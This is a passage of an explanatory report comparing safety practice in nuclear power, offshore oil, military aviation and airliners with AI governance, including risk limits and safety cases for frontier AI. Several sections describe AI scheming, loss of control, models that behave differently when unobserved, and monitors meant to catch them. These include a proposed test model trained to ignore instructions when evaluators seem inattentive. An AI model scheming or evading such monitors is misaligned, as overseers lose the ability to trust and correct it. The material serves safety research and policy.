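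This objection is reasonable, especially for the 1975 figure. Rasmussen's team studied only American reactors cooled and moderated by ordinary water, so Chernobyl was outside its scope. American reactors of that kind had one meltdown in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one was about 17 per cent, so the American record alone barely counts against the study. Two years after Three Mile Island, *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the study with experience, even concluded that the study's meltdown figure "cannot be an underestimation".

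However, TEPCO used the NRC's preferred method, an assessment specific to the plant, and its figure of one in a million was far more misleading than the crude world average would have been. A count of past accidents reflects everything that contributed to them, including tsunamis, careless managers and other factors that people forgot to model. Plant-specific assessments are better for deciding which pump to replace, but the crude count is a valuable check on how far to trust a very low estimate of total risk.

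No power reactor has melted down since 2011, and total experience has grown to roughly 21,000 reactor-years. The observed rate has fallen to about one melted core per 4,200 reactor-years, or one separate accident per 7,000. If the predicted rate is right, the chance of at least three accidents has risen to about 9 per cent. Part of this change is a correction, because rates calculated just after a disaster tend to be too high.

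The average estimate for American plants in the NRC's review was a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year, the same as Rasmussen's figure. With about 100 reactors, that implies a 1 in 200 chance each year of a core-damage accident somewhere in the country. Designers of new reactors claim rates between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 25 million. The operating experience likely to accumulate this century could not confirm those rates.

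### The harm from giving up nuclear power

Reactors have melted down more often than the industry expected, but they have killed few people compared with other ways of making electricity. Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, 3 for gas and 25 for coal. The gas and coal deaths are mostly from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and from the Fukushima evacuation. Using the Chernobyl Forum's projection of 4,000 eventual deaths would roughly double that figure, but coal would still be hundreds of times deadlier.

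At Fukushima, the evacuation did far more measurable harm than the radiation. According to the International House of Japan (2026), as many as 160,000 people had to leave their homes, and some faced bullying and discrimination where they settled. By March 2020, Fukushima prefecture had attributed about 2,300 deaths, many of them elderly people, to the strain of the disaster and displacement. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation. Some of the evacuation was probably unnecessary in hindsight, but officials ordered it without knowing how much worse the accident would become.

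Economists have also tried to measure the harm from replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels:

- Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany, which closed about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They compared hourly data from power stations with a model of what would have happened otherwise, and found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.
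- Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied Japan, where closing reactors raised electricity prices and people used less heating. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths from cold in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014.
- Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang studied the slowdown in building reactors after Chernobyl. They estimated that the resulting air pollution cost 318 million years of life worldwide.

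The estimate for Chernobyl is the least certain, because it depends on a guess about how many reactors countries would otherwise have built over several decades. American utilities had already stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, mainly because of cost and slower growth in demand. The German and Japanese studies cover short periods with detailed data, so their conclusion that the closures killed people is much harder to dispute.

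Opponents of strict AI regulation draw on this history. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that excessive caution about nuclear power was perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime, and that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Pinker made a milder version of the nuclear argument in his debate with Russell. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it for several years could cause more deaths than the accidents that the delay prevents. The people who died because of the delay would be hard to identify, like those who died from coal smoke in Germany, so politicians would face little pressure to count them.

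The three economic studies give some support to Russell's reply that the industry held itself back by neglecting the risk, since the losses they measure all followed an accident. If the RBMK's designers had fixed the control rods in 1983, or TEPCO had waterproofed its basements in 2008, there would have been far less reason to close reactors elsewhere. On this reading, the studies support both preventing the first disaster and not overreacting to it.

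The comparison also depends on how bad the worst case is. A meltdown can ruin a region, but its physics limit the damage. Decades of accidents have shown roughly how much harm one does, so average deaths per terawatt-hour are informative. The average harm from AI so far can't show how much harm a superintelligence that escaped control would do, because the data include no such event. People who consider that outcome impossible can reasonably apply the nuclear lesson to AI unchanged. For people who give it even a small probability, the lesson applies to rules on chatbots or medical software, but not to rules on the most capable systems.

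### Risk limits for AI

The nuclear industry has numerical limits that AI policy researchers would like to copy. Under the NRC's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1 per cent to the local risk of dying from cancer. These risks are hard to calculate, so the NRC mostly uses the frequency of core damage instead, with a usual limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

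Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed that AI developers should likewise have to prove that their risks are below limits set by a regulator. They offered these examples:

| Outcome | Example limit |
|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI-enabled biological weapons become a major global threat | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI-enabled misinformation becomes a major threat to democracy | 1 in 10,000 |
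| AI causes an unprecedented concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |

They stressed that the numbers were only illustrations, and the table does not include the period they cover. The period matters a great deal. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for each system would allow a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year across 100 systems.

The limit on losing control of AI is fairer to compare with the NRC's limit on deaths than with its limit on core damage, which is ten times looser. Most core damage kills nobody outside the plant, whereas Wasil and colleagues include human extinction among the possible results of losing control. Rasmussen's team put an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600, and the NRC's limit for people living beside a reactor is 0.1 per cent of that, or 1 in 1.6 million. If losing control of AI killed everyone, a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 would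 expose every person on Earth to 16 times the risk that the NRC allows for those neighbours.

AI law in 2026 contains little of this kind. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess such risks, but sets no maximum probability. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lets the companies that sign it decide which risks they will accept. The companies' own safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. For example, a company may promise stronger safeguards once a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon.

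Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung defended this approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They thought companies should use probabilities of harm to help choose capability thresholds, but should base most decisions on the capabilities, because current estimates of these probabilities are too unreliable. A capability threshold, like the NRC's limit on core damage, is a measurable stand-in for deaths. Nuclear engineers can roughly connect core damage to deaths by estimating how often a damaged core would breach its containment, how much radioactivity would escape and how many people would be downwind. Nobody has worked out comparable steps from a model's score on a biology test to an epidemic.

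The world has too little operating experience to confirm even the nuclear limit. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, more than the world has accumulated. The NRC can still use its limit because it gets evidence from smaller events. When a pump fails or a plant loses outside power, its staff calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong, and publish the results every year. An AI regulator could start a similar programme before anyone agreed on a limit. It would need incident reports from companies and a model of which further failures would have turned each incident into a disaster.

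## Piper Alpha and Nimrod: when a written safety argument protects and when it does not

Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to prove that their risks are acceptable before they go ahead. British law has required something similar of offshore oil companies since 1992. Each company must write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The government introduced the rule after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. But a safety case can be badly wrong. In 2006, the year after engineers finished the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard.

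### A pump without its safety valve

Two pumps on Piper Alpha sent condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas, towards the shore. On 6 July 1988 the day shift took the safety valve off one of them for maintenance and covered the hole with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew about planned work on the first pump, but apparently not about the missing valve, which had a separate permit. They started the first pump, and condensate leaked past the plate and exploded at about 10 p.m.

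Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual control to keep divers from being sucked into the intakes, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the fire. About 20 minutes later, the heat burst a large gas pipeline. Many of those who died had gone to the accommodation block to wait for helicopters that could not land.

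Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators find the hazards on their platforms themselves and defend their reasoning to a regulator in a safety case, because they knew the platforms best. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, he saw a safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He also kept some detailed rules on equipment and procedures, but officials tend to write such rules after accidents and struggle to keep up with new technology.

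Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, later argued against adopting this system in the United States. She thought detailed rules based on past experience would work better, and cited the US Navy's nuclear submarines as an example. Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop the offshore system as a British regulator, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argued that detailed rules suit the navy because one organisation runs a few similar designs, whereas oil installations differ in type, equipment and owner. AI is closer to the oil industry in this respect. There have been few serious AI accidents to base detailed rules on, and each generation of models can do things the last could not.

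### Did offshore work become safer?

Leveson also wrote that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures did not support her claim. But the figures he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the new rules, so they cannot show what the rules changed.

Wilkinson's best evidence was the consultancy Vectra's 2003 review of earlier research. It found good evidence that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, and some of these companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. The evidence on safety culture was mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

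The absence of another disaster is not strong evidence either. British waters had no platform accident on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 30 years after 1992. But Piper Alpha was the only one in the 21 years from the start of British offshore gas production to 1988. If such disasters had continued at an average of one every 21 years, the chance of 30 years without one would have been about 24 per cent.

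In the 2020 University of York paper *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little serious research in any industry on whether safety cases are worth their cost. They work on safety cases themselves, so they had no obvious reason to play down the evidence. They add that the same is true of most safety activities, and that the useful comparison is with what else a company could have spent the money on.

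### The Nimrod fire

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into a bay beside a fuel tank. There it touched a duct carrying hot air from the engines. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no extinguishers.

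The danger had built up in stages, as the manufacturer fitted the duct around 1969, extended it to supply extra air conditioning around 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment around 1989. New military regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every aircraft, which gave engineers a reason to examine all three changes together.

BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, did most of the work on Nimrod's safety argument between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence team finished it in 2005. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was in both groups, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable".

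The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that anyone familiar with the aircraft could have corrected:

| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire in the bay | The bay had no such equipment |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
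| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

If the safety case's figure for leaks applied to a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. The mechanics who repaired the leaks could have pointed out the error, but few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew that the safety case existed. The full version was available on one computer terminal at a BAE site.

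### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod safety case was undermined by the assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Everyone involved shared this assumption, so they treated the safety case as paperwork confirming what they already believed.

The Nimrod's record was weaker evidence of safety than they supposed. The RAF had already lost three Nimrods to other causes, including one that ditched in the sea with a fire its crew could not put out. The record also covered different operating conditions. The Nimrod had no permanent refuelling equipment in its early years, and from the late 1990s the RAF used the ageing fleet more heavily, in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. Fuel leaks had been common since the 1970s, and Haddon-Cave used Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" to describe how people had come to accept them. In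 November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and he thought this should have alerted everyone to the danger.

The checks also failed because each organisation relied on another. BAE led its customer to believe the work was complete and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. The final approval came during a slide presentation.

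Haddon-Cave severely criticised ten individuals, but he traced part of the failure to the ministry's reorganisation after 1998. Its logistics branch had to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years, and financial targets replaced airworthiness as the priority. Haddon-Cave blamed structure, culture and procedure, and rejected a coroner's accusation that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety".

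### The recommendations and what became of them

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them invaluable. He recommended an independent airworthiness authority and a single, short document for each aircraft. The armed forces or the regulator would write this document instead of paying a contractor, and mechanics and aircrew would have a major role. He also wanted to rename it a "risk case", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to look for reasons to believe it is.

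The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, but the authority's manual still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as an argument that a system is safe. The authority also admits that too many of these documents have contained evidence with no argument connecting it. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, included the Nimrod faults in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

The faults were familiar even before Nimrod. Cullen, who had done most to spread safety cases, heard within a decade how companies could comply with the method without learning anything. At his inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which reported in 2001, witnesses said that consultants wrote the railways' safety cases and that auditors followed paper trails without visiting the tracks. One witness said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

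### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each is simple enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the smaller claims, if true, establish the larger one. The fuel depot with an operator and an automatic switch could have this safety case:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The tank will overflow at most once in a million fillings | The three claims below, and multiplication |
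| The operator misses the mark at most once in 1,000 fillings | Shift records |
| The switch fails at most once in 1,000 uses | Workshop tests |
| The operator and the switch fail independently | None |

The table makes the missing evidence easy to see. A reviewer who asks about the last claim will probably find that the operator's screen and the switch depend on the same float. Without that row, the safety case would look complete, and the depot's staff could spend years improving the switch tests without making the tank much safer.

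Confirmation bias makes people likely to leave out such a row, even when nobody is lying. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) defines it as seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached while tending to ignore evidence against it. Engineers look for mistakes in a test that fails, and may run it again, but they rarely look for mistakes in one that passes.

Leaving out some test results can greatly weaken the evidence in a safety case. Suppose a dangerous system passes any given test nine times in ten. It would pass all 30 of its tests only about 4 per cent of the time, so a complete set of passes would be informative. But it would almost always pass at least 20, so readers learn almost nothing from a safety case that includes only 20 successful tests and omits the others.

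Leveson argued in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 post to an engineers' mailing list, that reviewers suffer from the same bias because they begin with an argument built to persuade them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Wilkinson answers that Britain and Australia rely on a skilled regulator to challenge the operator. That is a good answer for offshore oil, but it shows that most of the protection comes from the regulator's challenge rather than the document.

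### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to decide whether to release a system, and that regulators use them to check compliance. It suggested that an explicit argument would make gaps in a company's risk assessment easier to spot.

Google DeepMind has produced a safety case to show that a model is unable to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI has gone further towards making the method routine. In September 2026, during a pause in its most advanced training, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those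 for aircraft or reactors. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

Requiring the documents during training avoids one of Nimrod's problems. BAE began its work more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when any serious fault would have required an expensive redesign. An AI developer that finds a gap halfway through training can still stop or change the training.

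### What the arguments contain

DeepMind's safety case is an inability argument. DeepMind argues that the model lacks the skills to cause a certain harm, citing its poor performance on tests of those skills. The argument is clear, but it no longer holds once a model acquires the skills. The developer then has to show that the model will not use them to cause the harm, or that safeguards would stop it.

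Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model that might undermine its developers' control:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Thorough tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company's own staff were using it.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning aimed at it.

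The third claim depends on the fourth, because if monitors would miss an attempt, a company learns very little from seeing none. The argument can look complete without the fourth claim, just as the depot's safety case could look complete without its missing row.

Wasil and colleagues divide the technical evidence into how a model behaves, what happens inside it and how the developer trained it. Behaviour alone is weak evidence about a model that might act differently when it thinks nobody is watching. They suggest training two models to behave identically on a set of questions, but training one of the models to ignore instructions when it believes its evaluators are inattentive. Developers would then have to identify that model using only tools for examining its internal workings. If they failed, the tools could not yet support a safety case, whatever those tools seemed to show about the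 company's real product.

### Who checks them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and then advises the company's leaders, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In November 2026 the company also began admitting assessors from four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

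Outside access helps only if the assessors examine the system that people will use. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, pointed out that the public cannot confirm that the model a company tested is the one it released, or that the published record of the tests is complete. The Nimrod's safety case described an aircraft that differed from the real one in its equipment, use and condition. An AI safety case could go wrong in the same ways if the company updated the model after testing it or if customers connected it to tools the testers had not considered.

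*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows that outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a written safety argument. The reviewers held DeepMind's document to the standard for a decision to release a model, which is stricter than the standard for research. They found its main claim too vague, its purpose unclear, and its description of the model's surroundings inadequate, including the people and systems that would oversee the model. The test results gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities altogether, because the tests measured behaviour on particular tasks.

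The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, arguments that the system was *not* safe, and recommended them as a powerful remedy for the authors' confirmation bias. This is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted from a "risk case", and it takes more effort than completing a checklist. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a list of objections to consider, including whether they have looked for evidence against their claim. That is a good question, but the Nimrod teams showed how easily people can tick a box without doing the work.

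Alek Westover, of the AI Futures Project, makes a more basic criticism in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). He is responding to proposals that a company should halt development whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgement under pressure from companies to approve, and dangerous development would continue with the auditors' endorsement. He adds that a check at release comes too late to prevent other harms, such as the theft of a company's research.

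Westover's first point is a strong objection to treating an approved safety case as proof, but a weaker objection to requiring one. If nobody can write a convincing argument, an honest auditor should reject every attempt, and the company would have to stop. No current law produces so strict a result. Whether auditors would reject every attempt depends on their power to refuse. An offshore operator in Britain cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case, but Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

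## Airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX: how trust was earned and then misplaced

Commercial flying is the best evidence that engineers can make a dangerous technology safe, and LeCun cites it when he argues that AI will follow the same path. A regulator must certify a new airliner's design before the plane can enter passenger service. But in October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that the American regulator had approved without fully understanding it kept pushing the nose down.

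### The safety record

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than five by 1969 (Werfelman, *80 Years of Aviation Safety*). The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, or about 0.18 per million. The rate has fallen roughly two-hundredfold since 1959, though the older figures cover only jets and IATA's include turboprops.

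The fatal accident rate is still falling from the one in 3.5 million recorded in 2012–2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the rate for jets was 60 per cent lower in the last decade than in the one before, while departures rose by 22 per cent. Single years vary a lot because there are so few crashes. In 2025, eight fatal accidents killed 394 people on board, with more than three-quarters of the deaths in just two of them. Boeing counts only 67 deaths on board that year, mainly because it leaves out an Air India crash that killed 241 people on board and whose cause is still officially undetermined.

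Boeing and the airlines have an interest in looking safe, but airliner crashes are hard to hide, so these figures are more trustworthy than most that industries publish about themselves. Many people died while the industry was learning. By Boeing's count, 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959 have killed about 31,700 people, including those on the ground and in other aircraft.

### Where the safety came from

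Some of the improvement came from technology, such as the turbine engines, pressurised cabins and radar that civil aviation adopted from the military after the Second World War. The rest came from finding out why aircraft crashed and making everyone act on the findings. *Unsafe at any AUC* quotes the aviation saying "checklists are written in blood", which means that people learned what to put on them from fatal accidents.

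The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires the country where an airliner crashes to investigate and report on the cause. But the International Air Transport Association found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and in Africa only 19 per cent. In the United States, the investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the airline. When the FAA decides that a type of aircraft has a dangerous fault, it can order every American owner to fix it or stop flying.

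Airlines also learn from accidents that almost happen. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, nobody had passed on a warning about the Davis-Besse incident before the accident at Three Mile Island. The FAA responded to the TWA crash by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which removes names before it shares the reports. Pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty, so they have a reason to describe near misses that nobody else saw. The Flight Safety Foundation had already created the first international system of this kind.

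Aviation also has many flights to learn from. About 17 million flights without a fatal accident would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fatal accident rate was below one in 5.6 million flights. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, so they take about five months to make 17 million. The nuclear industry does not have enough experience to confirm even a much looser limit.

But these totals describe the whole fleet, and a new model starts with no flights of its own. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in the 22 months before regulators grounded it. If an average of 150 aircraft each flew five times a day, they made about half a million flights in that time. That works out to one fatal crash per 250,000 flights, about twenty times the recent world rate.

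### MCAS

The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it. Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harshest judgements are open to dispute, but its factual claims rest largely on Boeing's emails and presentations. The government's inspector general and an international panel of regulators reported similar facts about the FAA.

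The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. To compete with a new, more efficient Airbus, Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them differently. This changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall, in which a wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did this when a sensor on the side of the aircraft showed too steep an angle. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

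Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force refuelling tanker:

| | Tanker | 737 MAX as first certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle sensors used | At least two | One |
| Times it could act in one episode | Once | Repeatedly |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement each time |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Carry out a separate emergency procedure |

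According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on the tanker was sufficient evidence for the MAX. As with the Therac-25, one machine's safe record was poor evidence that another with fewer safeguards would be safe.

At first, MCAS on the MAX could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in manoeuvres that airliners rarely make. In March 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. To meet a safety requirement, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. It did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. In the original analysis, engineers had not studied false readings from a single sensor because they judged it unnecessary. One of the hazard documents still gave the old limits when the FAA certified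 the aircraft.

Boeing relied on the pilots to correct any malfunction. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA or the airlines.

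Airline pilots did not know MCAS existed. On the day managers approved the more powerful version, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to remove the system from the flight manual, and an official who had not heard about the redesign agreed. The committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, said the company did not want to give pilots more information than was useful. That is a reasonable aim for a machine with thousands of parts, but Boeing also had a financial motive. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX, and Southwest had ordered 200. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

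In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In 2016 another asked whether repeated activations were a safety problem, and a colleague replied that they were not, except that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could act repeatedly or that the simulator test had gone badly. Between them, people at Boeing knew everything needed to predict the crashes, but apparently no one with the power to change the design knew all of it.

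### The crashes and the months between them

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a newly fitted sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew struggled until a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them which switches would cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warning messages but did not mention the switches.

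The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. The new crew did not know how the previous one had survived nearly the same malfunction.

Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that a mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor repair. But both pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that pilots should be able to handle emergencies, but designers should not leave "inadvertent traps" for them.

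Within days, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for handling the fault, but neither named MCAS. In December, FAA engineers estimated that without a software fix, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, expecting it by July 2019.

Going by the estimate's own figures, keeping the MAX in service was less reckless than it sounds. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, so 15 crashes in 30 years would be about one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate roughly 200 aircraft-years, with about a 2 per cent chance of a crash. That was still a large risk to accept for one known fault in a new airliner.

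The estimate also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The FAA knew of two crews who had faced the fault in flight. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. Two crews are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the FAA learned about them only because one had crashed, which biases the sample. But if half of all crews failed, the chance of another crash before July would have been about 65 per cent.

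On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS four times. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. Stephen Dickson, who took charge of the FAA later that year, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made the estimate. He later wrote that the agency had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS in that crash.

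### Delegated certification

In delegated certification, a manufacturer's own staff carry out safety approvals for the regulator. The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The people who design an aircraft system understand it best, and a government agency could hardly employ enough specialists to repeat all their work. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

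The FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. It had planned to keep approval of the two main safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated final approval of both to Boeing in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. About 45 FAA employees, only 24 of them engineers, oversaw 1,500 Boeing staff who acted on the agency's behalf.

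Those 1,500 people worked for Boeing while representing the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. At least four knew about the ten-second simulator test. No rule required them to tell the FAA about it, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

In another case, a representative learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert did not work on most MAX aircraft and agreed to delay the repair until 2020. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault and had told neither the airlines nor the FAA.

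American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily. That counts in the agency's favour, but the record came mostly from older designs, so it is weak evidence of how well manufacturers were approving new ones. Regulators had already grounded another new Boeing airliner, the 787, after its batteries caught fire in 2013. The committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent, much as 30 years of flying had convinced the Nimrod's engineers that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

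After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA both reviewed the approval of MCAS and concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. If they were right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented the crashes.

### What changed

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it. It can't delegate approval of a new kind of safety-critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Supervisors who interfere with the FAA's representatives face fines.

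The MAX began returning to service in late 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once in each episode, as it did on the tanker, and pilots train for the fault in a simulator. Boeing lists no fatal crash of a 737 MAX between then and the end of 2025. This supports the case for trusting engineers, since they corrected the fault once they had to, but the basic ideas behind the fix were available before the first crash.

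In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled its bolts. Nobody died. The 2020 law dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, but this was an assembly mistake. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the same factory, had warned its managers in 2018 that pressure to meet the schedule was making the work unsafe.

### What AI developers certify about themselves

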